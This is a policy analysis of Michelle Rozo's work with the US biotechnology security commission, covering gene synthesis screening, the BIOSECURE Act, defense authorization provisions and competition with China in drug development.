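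Young also didn't mention AI misuse, but he discussed hostile uses of biotechnology at length. In *Testimony of Senator Todd Young* (2025), he warned of enhanced Chinese soldiers and of attacks on American crops and livestock. Some of his claims went further than the evidence. He said that BGI had opened its data to the Communist Party, which Rozo's 2024 statement had raised only as a possibility. He also credited China with creating the first fully AI-generated prescription drug that year, but if he meant Insilico's lung drug, it was not yet available by prescription.

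The interviews were mostly about competition too. BioCentury and Bio.News quote Rozo on investment, supply chains and blood. She also appeared on a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) podcast, and the summary of CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Seize the Age of Biology* lists the economy, society, national security and ways to counter China.

The exception was the Brookings event on 30 April, which was about biosafety and pandemics. Rozo spent most of her time there on misuse. She used gene synthesis as her example because it turns a design on a computer into a physical thing. A DNA sequence in a file can't infect anyone, so a good time to check it is when a company prints it.

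By then researchers with federal funding for the life sciences had to buy from DNA makers that said they screened orders. Rozo called this a good step but said gaps remained. At least five agencies and parts of the White House shared responsibility, so none had screening as its main job. Nobody had a good way to test whether the screening worked, and it was unclear who would be liable if something went wrong. Companies also checked orders only against sequences already known to be harmful. With AI, she said, "we can design things that have similar functionality" but completely different DNA, which these checks might miss.

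That last remark was stronger than her testimony to the USCC, where she had spoken of what design tools might create "in the future". She now described an existing ability to disguise a function, but did not claim that anyone had used it to make a dangerous agent.

Rozo's remedy was the new federal body outlined in the final report. She called it "Biostar", and it would cost $1 billion over five years. It would send harmful sequences to DNA companies under controlled conditions to see whether the companies caught them. It would let people report mistakes without blame, as aviation does, and an independent board would investigate biological accidents as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It would also fund research into predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does, a problem Rozo said private companies had no incentive to solve alone.

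The controlled tests are probably the best part of this plan, because they would produce evidence the government now lacks. Predicting a sequence's function is harder, and a successful tool would need protection, because a tool that can help a DNA company recognize an unfamiliar sequence as dangerous could also help an attacker look for one.

Rozo also wanted secure testing of what AI could already do in biology, involving the national laboratories and industry. This went beyond the commission's formal recommendations. She did not say whether developers would have to submit their models, or what would happen if one failed.

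### Three years, and whose words they were

Press coverage of the report focused on a deadline. On the episode page for *Act Now or Fall Behind*, its broadcast interview with Rozo, BioCentury warns that the United States will give up its lead to China "within three years" unless the government acts urgently. This paraphrases the commission's statement, quoted by PharmaVoice, that the country "must take swift action in the next three years" or risk falling behind, perhaps for good. In December, NSCEB (2025) again described a three-year window to keep or regain leadership.

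The two versions differ because the commission put a date on the chance to act, and the loss of leadership could come later. Neither is a quotation from Rozo. At Brookings, she gave no date, saying that "without U.S. action, China will become the global leader in biotechnology."

Rozo told the BIO convention that "there is time to act but no time to wait". The same words appear in a letter that she and Young signed on behalf of NSCEB.

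Her account of where the United States stood relative to China also varied. She told the House that China was catching up and had overtaken the United States "in some key areas". At Brookings, she said that the speed of the change had surprised her and that "we're actually behind", before narrowing this to key areas. The commission's evidence supports only the narrower claim.

### Slow China down or build at home

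The commission adopted both approaches that Rozo had presented to the USCC in 2024. At Brookings she described its recommendations as "split between running faster and slowing China down". Young told the House that slowing China down meant guarding American data and inventions against theft and no longer treating Chinese state-owned companies as ordinary competitors. According to BioCentury, Rozo endorsed the BIOSECURE Act later in 2024, having declined to take a position on such measures that February.

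Many people in the industry wanted only the first half of the strategy. A signed commentary, BioCentury's *It's time to get real about U.S. biocompetitiveness*, argued after a House hearing in March 2024 that the best way to win was to expand American capacity. The writer wanted more money for research and manufacturing, stable regulation and openness to foreign talent, and thought that cutting off Chinese manufacturers before American ones could replace them would do real damage.

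The commentary drew on Tara O'Toole, Rozo's colleague at In-Q-Tel, who had testified at that hearing. O'Toole was worried about BGI, but her main complaint was that the United States had not built the world's largest genome collection itself. When asked about AI that might let anyone make a perfect pathogen, she said it was not "a credible near-term nightmare" and that such fears could hinder useful technology.

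Other critics doubted that Chinese progress was a loss for Americans. ChinaFile's *Closing the U.S. to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm* (2022) argues that biotechnology depends more than other high-tech industries on cooperation across borders, especially between the United States and China. John Maraganore, the former chief executive of the drug company Alnylam, said in February 2025 that Chinese innovation was "fantastic" and would benefit patients, according to BioCentury's *Embrace the competition from China, says Maraganore*. In August 2026, John Stanford of Incubate, an industry group, took a middle position in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Addressing China's Rise in Biotech by Removing Barriers*. Instead of blanket restrictions, he wanted separate policies for dependence on Chinese manufacturing, the movement of clinical trials abroad, and the licensing of Chinese drugs.

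Rozo came closest to answering these critics at the BIO convention. "This is not about where medicines are made," she said, but about who controls the intellectual property, the infrastructure and the supply chains. On that view, new American factories would not be enough if the drugs they made belonged to Chinese companies. NSCEB later described a future in which drug makers prefer to do their research in China and Chinese patients get the newest treatments first.

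This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks factories alone will solve the problem, but it is less convincing as a case for slowing China down. Rozo told the House that Chinese companies were inventing new drugs, which was "not just 'fast following'". If she was right, guarding American secrets will hold them back less than it would have when they mostly copied. The comparison with DeepSeek is also awkward, because DeepSeek built its model while the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips. It might have done better without the restrictions, but its model still came as a surprise.

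Some defensive measures make sense even if they don't slow anyone down. Hospitals can protect patients' data, and the military can avoid depending on a rival for essential medicines. Broad limits on research and trade are harder to defend, because they would also hurt American companies and patients. Rozo made one exception to the general separation from China, telling Brookings that work on safety standards should include the country because "biology doesn't respect borders".

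The other half of the strategy, getting the country to run faster, had a more immediate problem because the government was cutting the research funding it required. When the moderator at Brookings asked how the Trump administration's research cuts fitted with the commission's plans, Rozo praised the history of federal support and listed areas that needed more of it, but did not criticize the cuts. That was understandable, since she needed votes from both parties and the recommendations fell to 19 committees of Congress.

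## From recommendations to law: the defense acts and the August 2026 Senate testimony

Rozo returned to Congress on 4 August 2026 for a hearing of the Senate Finance Committee's health subcommittee, which Young chaired. *Prepared testimony of Dr. Michelle Rozo* (Rozo, 2026) states that Congress had taken legislative action on 40 of the commission's 49 recommendations and that 26 provisions had become law. This is a good record after 16 months for a temporary body that can only advise, but neither number shows how many recommendations the government has carried out.

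### What the two numbers count

Rozo cited the commission's online recommendation tracker. In its August newsletter, NSCEB describes the 40 as recommendations that "have seen bipartisan legislative action in either the House or the Senate". This wording doesn't require a vote. Introducing a bill probably counts, because many of the commission's main proposals have gone no further.

A provision is a single piece of a law, anything from a ban on suppliers to a request for a report. In September NSCEB added that the 26 provisions reflected 25 recommendations, "either in full or in part". That leaves 24 recommendations with nothing in law, and some of the other 25 may be only partly enacted. Provisions and recommendations also don't match one to one. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* links one bill to four recommendations, and two different bills for pilot factories to a single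 recommendation.

| Date in 2026 | Legislative action | Provisions signed into law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 32 provisions | 21 |
| 1 June | 36 recommendations | 26 |
| 1 August | 40 recommendations | 26 |

The January figures come from a letter by Young and Rozo in NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026). They are counts of provisions, while the figures from the later newsletters are counts of recommendations, so the middle column doesn't show steady growth. The last two rows are comparable, and over those two months four more recommendations were acted on but no new provision became law.

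The commission's lists of pending provisions also mix bill text with report language, the instructions that a committee publishes alongside a bill. The Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that these instructions are not legally binding, though agencies usually follow them to stay on good terms with the people who fund them. NSCEB therefore overstated their force in its July newsletter when it wrote that report language in spending bills has "the weight of law" once the bill leaves committee.

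### Fiscal year 2025: before the final report

The commission's first legislative success came four months before its final report. NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024), published on 18 December, lists four provisions in that year's defense act that came from proposals the commission had made in May.

Two requirements applied to the Defense Department, which had to publish a biotechnology roadmap every year and set up a "sandbox" where the department and companies could securely work out uses for AI in biology. The other two applied to the intelligence agencies, which had to assess China's biotechnology quickly and write a strategy for spotting biotechnology threats, especially in supply chains.

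The commission's strongest claim to having originated a measure is the requirement that the agencies assess Chinese biotechnology. Rozo had complained to the USCC that February about how little the United States tracked it, and Congress ordered the assessment within a year.

These four provisions may also be part of the total that Rozo gave the Senate. Burlin O'Connell (2025), in *CEO Innovation Policy Update*, counted 17 provisions in the fiscal year 2026 defense act that the commission had recommended. Adding the four from the year before gives 21, the number that Young and Rozo reported for 1 January 2026. The match could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, some of the provisions that Rozo presented as Congress acting on the 49-point plan became law before the plan existed.

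### Fiscal year 2026: a Pentagon office and a strategy

President Trump signed the fiscal year 2026 defense act, which contains most of the commission's legislative achievements, in December 2025. According to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), it requires the Defense Department to establish a Biotechnology Management Office, write a national security strategy for emerging biotechnology and increase domestic manufacturing. Burlin O'Connell adds that the department gained authority to fund pilot plants, which test whether laboratory processes work at larger scale.

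The office is the main change to how the department organizes its work on biotechnology, which no single office had overseen before. The strategy began as the Defense Biotechnology Strategy Act, a separate House bill by Chrissy Houlahan and Pete Sessions. In the final law it became section 246, which AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note* summarizes as a report to Congress on the security implications of biotechnology, with proposals for improving the department's approach. The report must consider whether a "grand challenge" research competition would be worthwhile, but the department is not required to hold one.

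Some signs suggest that the department is carrying this out. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment to work with the new office on a briefing comparing American biotechnology with that of rivals, according to NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026). The Pentagon had also made biomanufacturing one of its six critical technology areas. These steps show that biotechnology ranks higher in the department than before, but not that troops have received any new products, which was the purpose of the reorganization.

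### The BIOSECURE Act as enacted

The same act contains the BIOSECURE Act, the best-known of the measures that the commission supported but did not originate. Members of Congress were already promoting it in February 2024, but it "did not move forward in the last Congress", according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act of 2026* (2025). McIntosh's *Senate Passes 2026 NDAA Including BIOSECURE Act Amendment* (2025) reported that the Senate revived it as an amendment on 9 October 2025 and that the House bill had nothing similar. The negotiators kept it in the final text.

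The law bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern" and also covers contractors that use such equipment or services in their federal work. It puts similar limits on recipients of federal grants and loans, according to Goodwin Procter's *BIOSECURE Act Included in Final Draft NDAA Compromise Text* (2025). Early versions named BGI and several other Chinese companies. The enacted version instead draws on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and lets the White House Office of Management and Budget add others.

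The commission had recommended barring companies that work with security agencies or the health department from using certain Chinese suppliers. The law is broader in that it covers the whole government. But it restricts only what a contractor uses for its federal work, so a drug company can still hire a listed supplier for unrelated business.

The negotiators also narrowed the Senate's text, as Hogan Lovells' *US House Passes FY 2026 NDAA that Includes BIOSECURE* explains. Their most important change concerned Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. Medicaid normally covers a company's drugs only if the company has signed a supply agreement with the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the earlier text, a company that couldn't sign because it used a banned supplier might have lost Medicaid coverage too, leaving poor patients without access to its medicines. The final law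 lets such a company stay in the Medicaid rebate program.

The ban will take years to have its full effect. The budget office has until December 2026, a year after the signing, to publish its list. Officials must then write guidance and change the federal purchasing rules, and companies can keep existing contracts with listed suppliers for up to five years. The Pentagon updated its own list in June 2026, and Young praised it for identifying biotechnology companies with military ties. Hospitals and drug makers therefore have some warning about which companies to avoid, but the law has not yet forced many of them to switch suppliers.

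### Data and coordination, still waiting

The commission's proposals on biological data, which matter most for its argument about AI, have moved more slowly. Its recommendation on AI-ready data became the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, which has versions in both chambers. Members introduced the Web of Biological Data Act on 11 June 2026. America's Living Library Act would give the Interior Department 180 days to start sequencing organisms on public land.

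All three were still bills in August 2026. They have influential supporters, including Google DeepMind and its sister drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. Both companies understand what biological models need, but they also stand to benefit from data cleaned with taxpayers' money.

Some parts of the data agenda can advance without a new law. In July the National Science Foundation announced $400 million for a national network of AI-programmable cloud laboratories, which the commission had recommended in 2025. The foundation linked its announcement to the government's Genesis Mission, so the commission was not solely responsible, but this is still one of the clearest cases of an idea in the report receiving funding. The nearest equivalent for the Web of Biological Data is much weaker. House appropriators encouraged the National Institutes of Health to study whether a platform could link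 AI-ready medical datasets.

The National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which would carry out the commission's leading proposal, has also stalled. According to the Congressional Research Service, members introduced it after the final report, and it would direct the president to coordinate federal work on biotechnology. It would do this mainly through a National Biotechnology Coordination Office. In 2026 Stephanie Bice submitted it as an amendment to the next defense act, one of 13 amendments on the commission's list. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor, so submitting one does not guarantee a vote.

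It has probably moved slowly because a White House office that coordinates farming, medicine, research and regulation affects many committees and agencies. Instructions to the Pentagon affect far fewer, and they can go in the defense act, which Congress passes every year. Smaller proposals are easier to pass. Both the House and Senate farm bills, for example, include an Office of Biotechnology Policy in the Agriculture Department with $1 million a year, according to MassBio's *CEO Innovation Policy Update 08.06.26* (2026). That office would help one department take a consistent position, but it wouldn't settle disputes between departments.

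### Misuse has moved less than competition

Rozo's most detailed plan for preventing misuse was for gene synthesis screening, which Congress had not made mandatory by August 2026. The main proposal, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would make checks on DNA orders a legal requirement. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs endorsed it along with the data bills. NSCEB reported that 69 leaders in AI and national security published an open letter in June supporting screening legislation.

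Rules for federally funded researchers are a weaker substitute for a statute, which would give DNA makers a more stable standard. The rules don't bind private buyers, and a president can change them. On 5 May 2025, five days after Rozo praised the rules at Brookings, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them within 90 days.

Section 1654 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal year 2027 bill would require the defense secretary to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models. The Defense Department could not buy a model inconsistent with the framework.

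This goes further than the commission's own recommendations and is closer to the secure testing that Rozo discussed at Brookings. A purchasing rule is a reasonable place to start because it would give companies that want Pentagon contracts a reason to test their models, and other buyers might copy the standard. But it would do little about free biological design tools, whose developers may never sell anything to the government. The provision would also need a good framework, and experts still disagree about how to measure the risk.

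Section 882 of the Senate bill would stop certain companies that work with the department from giving sensitive synthetic biology information to foreign entities of concern. This might reduce misuse, but the section is mainly about competition with rival states.

The misuse proposals have made less progress than the competitiveness proposals, which had put a Pentagon office, a strategy and a ban on suppliers into law by the end of 2025. This is partly because the commission had asked for much less on misuse from the start. None of the 13 amendments it listed for the House would require gene synthesis screening or provide for testing AI models. In her August statement, Rozo mentioned neither AI nor misuse.

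### Fiscal year 2027: not yet law

The House committee's bill contains many smaller, practical measures. NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026) lists prizes for biotechnology research, a test of manufacturing equipment that troops could take with them, and a pilot program for cloud laboratories. Another pilot would monitor wastewater at military bases with a system that can detect pathogens not specified in advance, which could help detect engineered organisms as well as natural outbreaks.

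Both committees also asked for a briefing on the dried blood that Rozo described to the House in 2025. The briefing should help Congress check her "golden day", since the Pentagon will have to report how far the product has come. The Senate committee wants government auditors to examine whether military product specifications put biotechnology at a disadvantage. A specification that names a petroleum-based material, for example, can exclude a biological one that works equally well. Changing such a specification might help a new company more than a grant, because it would give the company a customer.

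Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212. In October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing it with the Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The contents of the final package remained unsettled on 3 December, when Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that the Senate Banking chair now supported adding limits on advanced chip sales to China. A day later, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Congress might release the package within days.

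None of these measures was law at that point. The commission's list of House provisions includes no counterpart to section 1654, so the section's future is uncertain. However, BIOSECURE survived the previous year's negotiations after appearing in only one chamber's bill.

### The wrong bill for research expensing

Rozo gave the Senate one example of a recommendation that Congress had acted on, and it was a poor choice. The commission had asked Congress to restore the full and immediate deduction of research costs. She thanked Young and Maggie Hassan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, for the American Innovation and Jobs Act, which she said "implements this recommendation".

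Companies could once deduct research spending in the year they spent the money. The 2017 tax law required them to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years, starting in 2022. Congress restored the immediate deduction in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025. Young and Hassan's separate bill had the same aim, but Hassan voted against the Act, as did every other Senate Democrat.

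Rozo's sentence is defensible if "implements" means that the bill contains the commission's idea, but a listener would easily conclude that the bill had changed the tax code. The commission didn't originate the idea, since the two senators had introduced versions of their bill in earlier Congresses. The change is also less useful to the youngest biotechnology companies than it sounds, because a company with no taxable income has no income tax to reduce.

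### Are Chinese cures bad for patients?

Most of Rozo's August statement was about China. She said it was surpassing the United States in key domains, particularly new medicines. In 2025, companies signed more than 150 licensing deals with Chinese biotechnology firms, worth over $135 billion. That was nearly three times the previous year's total, and 2026 was on course to break the record.

The figures are strong evidence that drug companies value Chinese research, but weaker evidence about which country leads. The headline value of a licensing deal normally includes payments the buyer owes only if the drug passes its trials and sells well, and most drugs fail. A survey that Reuters reported in the summer of 2026 still put the United States ahead in biotechnology innovation overall, though China clearly led in two of six areas, clinical development and supply chains.

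Rozo then said that people often ask her whether it would be good if China developed a breakthrough cancer therapy. She called the question fair and answered that what matters is "who controls it, and whether we can rely on them in a crisis". China had already restricted exports of critical minerals, so she saw no reason to assume it would keep supplying medicines during a conflict. She asked the senators to imagine American doctors rationing treatment.

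The danger is real for some medicines, but her answer combines invention, ownership and manufacture, which can each happen in a different country.

The fact that a drug was invented in China does little harm to patients by itself. In a typical licensing deal, a foreign company buys the right to develop and sell a drug outside China. It can then run its own trials and choose where to make the drug. Even if China stops a shipment, an American company keeps the knowledge it already has. The people who lose are mainly American scientists and investors, who miss out on work and profits. The United States may also lose skills over time, which is a good reason to fund research at home but not to reject drugs invented in China.

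A Chinese company has more power if it keeps the American rights to a drug, because it can then set the price or decline to sell. But US law lets the government use a patented invention without the owner's permission if it pays compensation. In a war, the patent would probably be a smaller obstacle than the lack of a factory and people who know how to make the drug.

Rozo's warning about rationing concerns where drugs are made. Patients are more likely to lose access to an old antibiotic whose ingredients come only from China than to a new cancer drug that Chinese scientists invented and an American company makes in Indiana. Her comparison with minerals holds here, because drug ingredients and minerals are both physical goods whose export a government can block. The licensing figures don't measure this risk. The survey the commission cited on drug companies' use of Chinese manufacturers is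 more relevant, but it doesn't show how many medicines have no other source.

Rozo could fairly reply that the three tend to go together. A country that discovers drugs and runs the early trials also develops suppliers and skilled workers, and a buyer may depend on the Chinese inventor for ingredients while it sets up its own production. This long-term risk is plausible, and the sensible response is to require buyers to set up production elsewhere and to keep stockpiles and second suppliers for essential drugs. Discouraging the deals would deprive patients of new treatments without making the supply of existing drugs more secure.

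Other witnesses at the hearing described American weaknesses that have little to do with China. Alan Palkowitz of the Indiana Biosciences Research Institute supported BIOSECURE as a defensive measure but said that many federally funded discoveries are too advanced for academic grants and too risky for investors. He added that investors were also moving money from young biotechnology companies into AI. According to MassBio, Rozo recommended about $1 billion in strategic capital, which might help with this funding gap.

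But money for development would not be enough for antibiotics. Kevin Outterson, who directs CARB-X, a nonprofit partnership that funds new treatments for resistant infections, described to the senators eleven small companies that had brought an approved antibiotic to market in the past decade. All nine that had been selling theirs for a meaningful time had gone bankrupt or suffered the economic equivalent.
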